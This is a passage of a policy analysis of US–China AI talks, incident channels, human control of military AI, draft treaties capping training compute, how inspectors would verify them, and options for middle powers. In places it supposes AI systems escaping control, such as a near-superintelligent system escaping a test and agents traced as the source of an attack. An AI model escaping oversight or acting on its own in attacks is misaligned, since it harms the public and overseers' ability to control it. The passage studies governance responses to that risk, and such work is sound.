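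*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline, which opened in 1963, was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It let the two governments exchange messages quickly but did not oblige either to send any.

The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 to reduce the risk of nuclear war is a closer model. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each would also give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and before launching a missile beyond its own territory towards the other.

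The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union defined which nuclear incidents required a warning, but the channel between the United States and China has no such definitions for AI. Incidents were easier to define for nuclear weapons because governments owned all the weapons and kept count of them, whereas AI incidents start in private companies and can spread before anyone notices.

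The duty to report unexplained incidents may be the most useful idea to borrow, since it lets a government send a warning before it knows the cause. Under a similar rule for AI, Washington could have sent a first warning when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A government could also adapt the advance notice of missile launches by telling its rival before a developer tests agents with strong hacking skills on internet-connected systems, though this would reveal what the developer was working on.

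A communication channel between rival governments works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a direct telephone link had connected the two defence ministries for years. Routine messages between technical offices might depend less on the political mood than calls between ministers do.

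### The record between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed risks, but the Americans also raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. No second round followed under President Biden.

The two countries have since made several announcements of very different weight.

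| Date | What happened | Form | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials discussed AI risks in Geneva | One meeting, with no joint statement | Any common position |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments | How either side would check |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety | Summit outcome | What the talks should produce |
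| 25 September 2026 | The two countries agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Written announcements | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
| 10 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing practices | Speech by one side | Which models and which tests |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions | Bessent's account on television the next day | What counts as a major action, and as involvement |
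| 20 November 2026 | Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi | Remarks to reporters | What they are, and when they will exist |

Neither the United States nor China has published a signed agreement on AI. The firmest commitments date from September, when the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), after the summit in Washington. Both governments announced the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

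The American and Chinese governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that on 28 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The difference in name matters little, but the two governments could just as easily disagree about what counts as an "incident".

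Bessent has described the most ambitious agenda. In September he said the talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in his November speech he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could improve safety more than alerts, because a developer can use them before its system causes harm.

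The White House had promised the next meeting of the dialogue by November, but neither government seems to have announced a session by early December. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and they also had trade and Iran to discuss. They may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 December, but Trump said on 4 December only that China would be represented in some way, so Xi may not attend in person.

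In Shenzhen the two presidents and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration on nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on reducing those risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The summit's format therefore does not explain the lack of a comparable text on AI.

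### Keeping humans in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

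China's account of the meeting is more general than Bessent's. Its state news agency reported that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. The two versions are compatible, but only Bessent's contains a military commitment. The November 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments confirmed it.

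TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, a question Centrum.cz raises. If software proposed 200 targets, a person who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than an hour to review them, and might still mostly accept the software's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, which makes a slow review less likely.

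The understanding could reduce the chance that software starts or escalates a war. It would have little effect on how superintelligence emerges, because a laboratory can build a superintelligent system without giving it any military role.

### Shared terms before red lines

Liu Chong thinks the US and China should agree on a shared vocabulary for AI risks before they try to agree on limits. He directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The Korean correspondent 최 summarised his argument in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* shortly after the September summit.

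Liu argues that AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. He wants governments to adjust their response as the risk changes, rather than rely on abstract red lines. They would first agree on how much independent action makes a system dangerously autonomous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk means a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or its models' parameters.

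This order makes sense for an incident channel, which can't work until both sides agree on what counts as an incident. It is less convincing for training, because a shared view of when developers should stop is already a kind of red line, and it changes nothing unless the governments promise to act on it. Experts could also debate definitions for years while the models improve.

Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the strongest American models are closed. This is reasonable on safety grounds, since those models are the most capable, but disclosure would also help Chinese developers catch up. His institute's link to the intelligence service will make American officials more suspicious of the proposal, though it also suggests that people close to the Chinese state take the subject seriously.

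### Two governments or the United Nations

Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". On the same day, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The next day, Trump said AI might be "too super" and announced joint guardrails without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

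These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to rules made by many countries but not to an arrangement between two. Global Times reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. The Chinese economist Cui Fan told the newspaper that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

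China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which also appeals to countries outside the leading two. The General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions in 2024, an American one on safe AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI in July. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month later Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

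Progress on military AI has been slow too. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, but the first ten years produced no treaty. UN meetings still give people from rival countries somewhere to talk. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode recorded alongside a UN conference on AI, security and ethics, features R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. These talks can continue when governments have stopped speaking to each other, but the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

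A UN office could also pass warnings to countries that belong to no bilateral channel. The arrangement between Washington and Beijing, for example, would not have helped Australia.

### What talking could change

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither much wants to slow down. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risk the most realistic short-term goal.

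Talks in which rival governments warn each other about incidents could make them more willing to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state becomes more willing to pause as its fear of losing control grows, and a warning from a rival is good evidence of danger. A government gains no prestige by admitting that its best system escaped from a test, so the admission is more believable than a speech about safety, which a rival might dismiss as an attempt to slow it down.

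Each side also has reason to use the talks to gather intelligence. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued in July that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read it and decide to say less.

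The most important incidents would be the hardest to report. If an American system close to superintelligence escaped, a prompt warning could show Chinese leaders that nobody had ordered an attack and help them protect their country's networks. It would also reveal how advanced the American project was, and Chinese leaders might respond by sabotaging the project before the developer regained control. An American president might stay silent for fear of that response, and a Chinese leader in the same position would be tempted to do the same.

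## Agreements to limit development and how they would be checked

Governments give up far more by agreeing to limit development than by warning a rival about an accident, which brings some embarrassment and reveals a few secrets. Each side forgoes systems it could have built and has to find out whether the other has really done the same. In a trust dilemma, reliable checks could be enough to sustain such an agreement. The United States and China have not published a draft agreement as part of their dialogue, but researchers have written several proposals.

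### A treaty against large training runs

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It starts from the premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full treaty text that would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition without explaining how one would work. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as an illustration.

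The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. They would be the council's only members at first, and its decisions would need every member's agreement. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to join the treaty, partly because only countries that join could own large numbers of AI chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but its disputed status complicates any treaty with China. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

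The main limits apply to training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Illegal |

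These limits are strict. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the maximum. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies could keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the Council could cap annual production to stop a country from stockpiling chips before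 leaving the treaty.

A limit on compute alone would still let developers get more out of each operation. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

A government that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days. The Council could then order an inspection. The host country would have to allow it within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a project, from cyberattacks to air strikes on its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. This resembles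 the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, except that the agreement would specify in writing what could trigger an attack.

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods work, there are strong protections against misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to begin. Because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place even if the other thought these conditions had been met.

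### Three other proposals

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a slower path to superintelligence, called Plan A, instead of a halt. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a digest, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of AI chips at audited sites. AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment. People would then deploy millions of these systems.

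The philosopher William MacAskill would leave more decisions for later. Under his proposal, governments would first define a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, and a global convention would govern what follows. Besides loss of control, his concerns include how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, who gets the resources of space, and how to treat digital beings that might be sentient. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates the proposal and several papers on international AGI projects to 26 January 2026.

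Governments may find it easier to promise a future convention than to stop AI development now, but delegates would then have to negotiate while AI was changing fastest. The START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation, whereas an intelligence explosion might last only months. A convention would need either a draft prepared in advance or a pause long enough to write one.

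A fourth approach is to put the most advanced research into one international project and forbid it everywhere else. Its model is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous atomic work and licensed the rest. The Security Council's permanent members would have had no veto over punishing violators, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, refused to surrender its veto and continued developing its own bomb.

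| Proposal | What it permits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Use of existing models, and small training runs | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Plan A | Managed progress, with a long pause before superintelligence | The United States and China |
| MacAskill's convention | Development up to an agreed threshold, then whatever the convention allows | The governments taking part |
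| Joint project | Advanced research in one project only | An international authority |

A joint project would remove the fear that a rival might finish first, but it would leave whoever directed the project with no competitor. It would need much the same verification as a halt, because its members must be sure that nobody has kept a national laboratory. Rendall and colleagues expect an agency or monopoly for AI to face some of the obstacles that have long frustrated plans for international control of atomic energy. They think joint safety research could succeed even if such plans fail.

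### How inspectors would check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and still concludes that there are workable ways to verify agreements on AI. Most proposals combine several methods, because one method may catch a country that can evade another.

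Inspectors would begin by counting chips. New chips are easier to count because few companies make them, and inspectors could record each one at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. For chips already in use, governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians who build data centres. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so governments couldn't simply wait for new chips to outnumber old ones.

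Electricity use helps reveal undeclared chips. If each H100, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 of them needs 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. A site with 10,000 needs 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and a site with 100 needs no more than a supermarket.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Under MIRI's draft, a company could run an existing model for its customers but not train a large new one. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so slow cables between the chips would largely prevent training while still allowing the company to run models. Equipment beside the chips could also record their power use and network traffic.

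An operator would keep logs of all the work its AI chips did, and inspectors could repeat a random sample to see whether they got the same results. If the operator had falsified 1% of the log entries, inspectors who repeated 300 randomly chosen entries would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was false (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). However, they would need access to the operator's models and data to repeat the work, and this method can't reveal chips the operator never declared.

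Checks built into the chips could reduce the need for foreign inspectors on site. A tamper-resistant chip could report its location and the type of work it was doing, or stop working without a valid licence. Present chips are not secure enough. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop checks that could withstand tampering by a capable state that would face severe consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Installing the checks would then take perhaps another one or two years if engineers could modify existing chips, or four if they had to replace them.

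Some activities leave little trace in hardware, so the last methods depend on people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics and keep track of where they work now. Both countries would continue to spy on each other, and the treaty would forbid them to interfere with each other's satellites. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum abroad, so an engineer who feared superintelligence would have a safe way to report a secret project from the inside.

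| Method | What it can reveal | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who has them | Now, but less reliably for old chips |
| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared sites | Now |
| Slow cables, cameras and resident inspectors | Illegal training at a declared site | Now, though foreigners may see secrets |
| Repeating logged work | False declarations | After more work on protecting secrets |
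| Checks built into chips | What a chip is doing, from a distance | In months for weak versions, two to five years for strong ones |
| Interviews, informants and spying | Secret projects and banned research | Now, with no guarantee of success |

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about timing and expects its verification technology to take one to two years, according to the digest. But Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Until they do, a treaty would need inspectors permanently on site, or the chips would have to stay switched off.

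### What a hidden project would need

The number of chips a secret project needs depends on how much training it plans to do. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 8-bit calculations at half its peak speed, or about 3.1 × 10²² operations a year. Nobody has an exact count of the world's chips, so the shares below assume a stock equivalent to 20 million H100s. If the stock were equivalent to 40 million, the shares would be half as large.

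| Operations in one year | H100s needed | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the limit in MIRI's draft) | 32 | 0.00016% |
| 10²⁵ (the European threshold) | 320 | 0.0016% |
| 10²⁶ (the Californian threshold) | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10²⁸ | 320,000 | 1.6% |

A violator could break the treaty's limit with 32 chips, which would fit in a small room. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with just under 10,000 chips could carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, roughly 300 times the limit.

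Records would have to reveal the treaty violations that spies cannot find. But 10,000 chips are 0.05% of the assumed stock, so a register that missed one chip in 2,000 could overlook enough for a 10,000-chip site. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 would fill 14 such sites. If a government were cheating, its police would not help find the chips.

Even so, the treaty would have some use, because a project would have to exceed the limit by a lot, for a long time, before it became dangerous. Developers had probably used 3 × 10²⁶ operations on a single model by 2025, and none of the models built by then was superintelligent. How long this margin lasts depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

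Plan A, a managed slowdown, tolerates more hidden compute than a complete halt would. If governments tracked 98.5% of the assumed stock of chips, the other 300,000 could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, but only if one owner gathered them all. The legal projects would have more than 60 times as many chips and would keep improving, so a cheater would struggle to overtake them. Under a complete halt, the same hidden project would have no legal competitor and could take the lead. A halt therefore needs better detection, unless governments also dismantle most of the chips.

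### How better algorithms weaken a treaty

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in about four years. Sixteen H100s could do that much in a week without breaking any rule on chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

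Their answer is the ban on research. If it slowed the improvement from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the same hundredfold gain would take about 11 years instead of four. They think this is feasible because frontier research depends on few people. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. After the Cold War, Western governments helped pay for civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists to keep them from selling their skills elsewhere, and a treaty could similarly fund other work for AI researchers.

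A ban on certain AI research is much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres. A few people with ordinary computers could look for a different approach to AI, and they might go unnoticed until they succeeded. Inspectors could also mistake legitimate work for a violation, since a technique that makes a medical model more efficient may also improve a general one.

AI systems that do research also make an agreement harder to check. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so their draft focuses on training and leaves companies fairly free to run the models they have. Coding agents have since taken on a large part of AI engineering. If such systems can do the banned research themselves, inspectors will learn less from interviewing human researchers and will need to know what people ask the models to do.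 Scher and colleagues accept that such controls would be more invasive.

Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence with widely available hardware. The AI Futures Project assumes that governments have about ten years before untrackable chips become feasible. Both views suggest that a treaty can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it permanently. Waiting to sign would shorten the delay, since at the historical rate a limit of 10²⁴ becomes three times as permissive every year.

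### Whether governments would accept it

A government may refuse to let foreigners into its data centres, particularly those its army and intelligence services use. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. That helps, but a government would most likely hide a project at these same sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political difficulties for detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. An agreement on large data centres avoids that problem because inspectors don't need to examine the devices.

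The AI Futures Project describes its system as needing no trust, but Friedman argues that even if the technology works, governments would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Although monitoring can detect violations, it can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change.

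He is right that the motive has to come from somewhere else, such as fear of losing control or of a war over who builds superintelligence first. MIRI has collected official Chinese statements since 2017 and considers them consistent evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance. But these statements don't show that China would consent to American inspectors in its laboratories.

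A state would gain the most from cheating if it believed it could control what it built. The draft makes cheating harder to hide, but an inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 28 years.

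An open break could be more dangerous than a secret project, because the treaty leaves the chips intact. If a country had a million H100s in declared sites and expelled the inspectors, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days. The treaty requires 12 months' notice and the surrender or destruction of the chips before withdrawal, but a country that wanted to race would ignore both. Scher and colleagues mention installing switches that would let each side disable the other's chips, using chips that need regular approval from several governments, and moving data centres to third countries. A government would have to be very confident in the treaty before it gave a rival such power over its economy.

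States outside the treaty pose a slower threat. If the United States and China were the only countries to stop, Scher and colleagues think the next developer might need a couple of years to reach the frontier. Denying that developer chips would lengthen the delay. Smaller countries could also build a treaty among themselves and invite the major powers to join later.

The two leading powers could also abuse their position. Under the draft, they could amend the treaty for every member without asking the others, and each could veto the other's decisions. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country and called it a Protective Action, the Council would review the attack, but the United States could block a finding against itself. Members outside the Council would have promised not to retaliate. Adding more countries to the Council would reduce this danger but slow urgent decisions.

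A government that tracks researchers and their computers could also use those powers against its domestic critics. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race threatens freedom more, because they expect that a successful private developer could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reason to accept some monitoring, but only if courts and legislatures can limit how governments use it.

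### What nuclear control shows

Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch former missile factories around the clock. START later required each to retire more than 4,000 warheads and involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

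Nuclear agreements have also failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but later left, then tested a bomb in 2006, and later sanctions did not make it disarm. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Governments have also attacked nuclear programmes when inspections and sanctions did not satisfy them, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025.

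People generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. The world has survived the several new nuclear powers that emerged anyway, but if MIRI is right about the danger, it would not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so a superintelligence treaty with a similar record might be a disaster. Those who expect a gradual transition to superintelligence can accept a less perfect treaty.

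Nuclear inspectors also have physical advantages. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and enriching uranium for a bomb requires specialised plants. Chips emit nothing distinctive, and millions are already in private hands. But most chips become outdated within several years, while plutonium remains usable for thousands.

The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States, which was ahead, asked the Soviet Union to stop first. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would stop at the same time, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give up the American lead. China might find these terms more acceptable than the Soviet Union found Baruch's, but it would be much harder to win support for them in Washington.

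### Building the tools before a treaty

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back tools that would make it possible to develop AI at a deliberate pace. They were asking for less than a treaty, and the government could act without other countries' consent. It could pay for research on secure chips, test inspection methods in its own data centres and improve estimates of where the world's chips are. The Oxford report also recommends early research, because it would make a later agreement cost less and raise fewer security concerns.

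If strong checks take two to five years to develop and at least another year to install, a president who first asked for them during an intelligence explosion would get them too late. That is a good reason to start developing them now. The work would also be useful without a treaty, since a chip that reports its location makes smuggling easier to detect.

China would still have to trust the monitoring device. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, so China is unlikely to accept a device that American engineers designed in secret. A device that both countries could take apart and test would reveal more to each side, but would be much more useful for an agreement.

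## What countries without a frontier developer can do

A first treaty on superintelligence would need only two governments to sign it, but it would affect every other country. Middle powers are the best placed of those other countries to act. They have real economic or diplomatic weight but no realistic prospect of leading in frontier AI, and they include Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Days after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, Gideon Rachman argued in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse.

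### The position of a middle power

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems came to do most AI research and no agreement limited AI. The race could end with one superpower dominating the world, a trailing superpower starting a war to prevent that, or a loss of control over AI. A middle power could lose its independence in the first case and its population in the other two, with little say in any of them.

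Britain and France have nuclear weapons, which may protect them from conquest if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. But they could hardly use those weapons to stop a dangerous project because, as the paper points out, their red lines would be unclear and a nuclear threat can't be carried out gradually.

Middle powers are economically exposed even if AI never becomes superintelligent. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht observes that a country with leading AI companies can tax them and support the workers they displace. If American AI replaces workers in Spain, much of the income those workers used to earn goes to companies that the Spanish government can't easily tax.

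A middle power can respond in four ways. It can side with a superpower, get guaranteed access to frontier models, build its own capacity (alone or with others), or join a coalition to prevent superintelligence.

### Siding with a superpower

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the first strategy the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The strategy succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. The superpower must then also respect its ally's sovereignty, which the ally could no longer defend.

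Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patron has a 60% chance of being first, an 80% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding war and a 70% chance of respecting its ally afterwards. The chance of all four is about 27%. If the rival had the same chances of keeping control and avoiding war, and a 20% chance of sparing the country after winning, the country's total chance of a good outcome would rise to 32%. A neutral country that either winner would spare half the time would also have a 32% chance. Siding with a patron therefore helps only if the patron's gratitude raises the country's chances more than the rival's resentment lowers them, and it doesn't reduce the risk of war or loss of control.

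Some countries get a lot in return for their support. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the UAE as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The UAE became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. It gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI, and it could bargain because it had capital and energy to offer.

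The UAE has gained data centres and access to advanced models, but the United States still requires a licence for most chips sent there. Iran's bombing of Amazon's data centres in the UAE showed that hosting American infrastructure can make a country a target.

### Guaranteed access to frontier models

A country that depends on foreign models needs some assurance that it won't lose access to them. In June 2026, foreign nationals, including citizens of American allies, lost access to Anthropic's best models.

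*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes compute-for-access deals. A middle power would build data centres quickly and offer their capacity to American AI companies. In return, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in that country. The deals would be with companies because an unrelated dispute could derail an agreement with the US government. If the government later tried to cut off access, the companies would have a commercial reason to resist.

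An essay from the research group Forethought makes this the first stage of a larger plan. According to the essay, American companies will probably build superintelligence and, by default, leave middle powers far behind. But the United States needs allies to beat China, so the essay recommends that middle powers help it and make sure they are rewarded. Besides building data centres, they should use AI widely, because AI companies lose more by cutting off a large customer. They could also buy large stakes in AI companies in exchange for guarantees.

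The essay suggests that access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, experts, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. If three-quarters of these other inputs were abroad, other countries would receive a little over half of the value if AI companies kept 30% of it, but only 15% if AI companies kept 80%. Competition between developers would help keep the AI companies' share down, but an intelligence explosion that left one developer far ahead would end that competition.

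Companies also have to obey export controls, even when they have signed foreign contracts. A host country could seize model weights stored in a data centre on its territory, but that possibility gives the US government a reason to forbid storing them there.

Forethought wants middle powers to have an alternative to relying on the United States. If the United States refused them access, they would turn to China and threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment. Later, they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. Forethought admits that the threat to supply China is far outside what politicians would consider today. Chinese open-weight models already offer a weaker alternative.

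### National and pooled capacity

Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes the dilemma that leads governments to consider building their own AI. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the suppliers can withhold the best capabilities, take their data or impose bad terms. If they don't, they fall behind economically and militarily. The paper argues that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, could escape this dilemma by pooling those resources.

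Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* accepts that no coalition can match American spending on AI. It reports that private AI investment in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025, and that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Ten countries that each spent $5 billion a year would together reach about 7% of that $700 billion. The paper recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost.

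A country with its own data centres and engineers can run an open-weight model in its hospitals and power grid if an American company cuts it off. It can also test foreign models instead of relying on their makers' assurances. Building these capabilities is a more modest aim than building superintelligence, but it has some value for national survival. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Siyi Liu, 2026) favours partnerships in which countries contribute different strengths, rather than attempts at independence.

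On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway promised to explore shared hosting of computing equipment, and closer cooperation on testing between Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains these promises, does not include a budget.

If a pooled project did reach the frontier, it would add another competitor to the race. Its members might be more careful than the existing developers, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually makes a disaster more likely.

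### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed a treaty under which middle powers would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The proposal is based on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which suggests that preventing the race is the safest choice for middle powers because their alternatives look so poor.

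The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a country could sign without having to confront a superpower almost alone, and each new signature would show the others that they had partners. Rough figures for 2025 show that the population requirement is harder for rich democracies to meet.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
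|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5–6% |
| Adding Japan | 22% | 7% |
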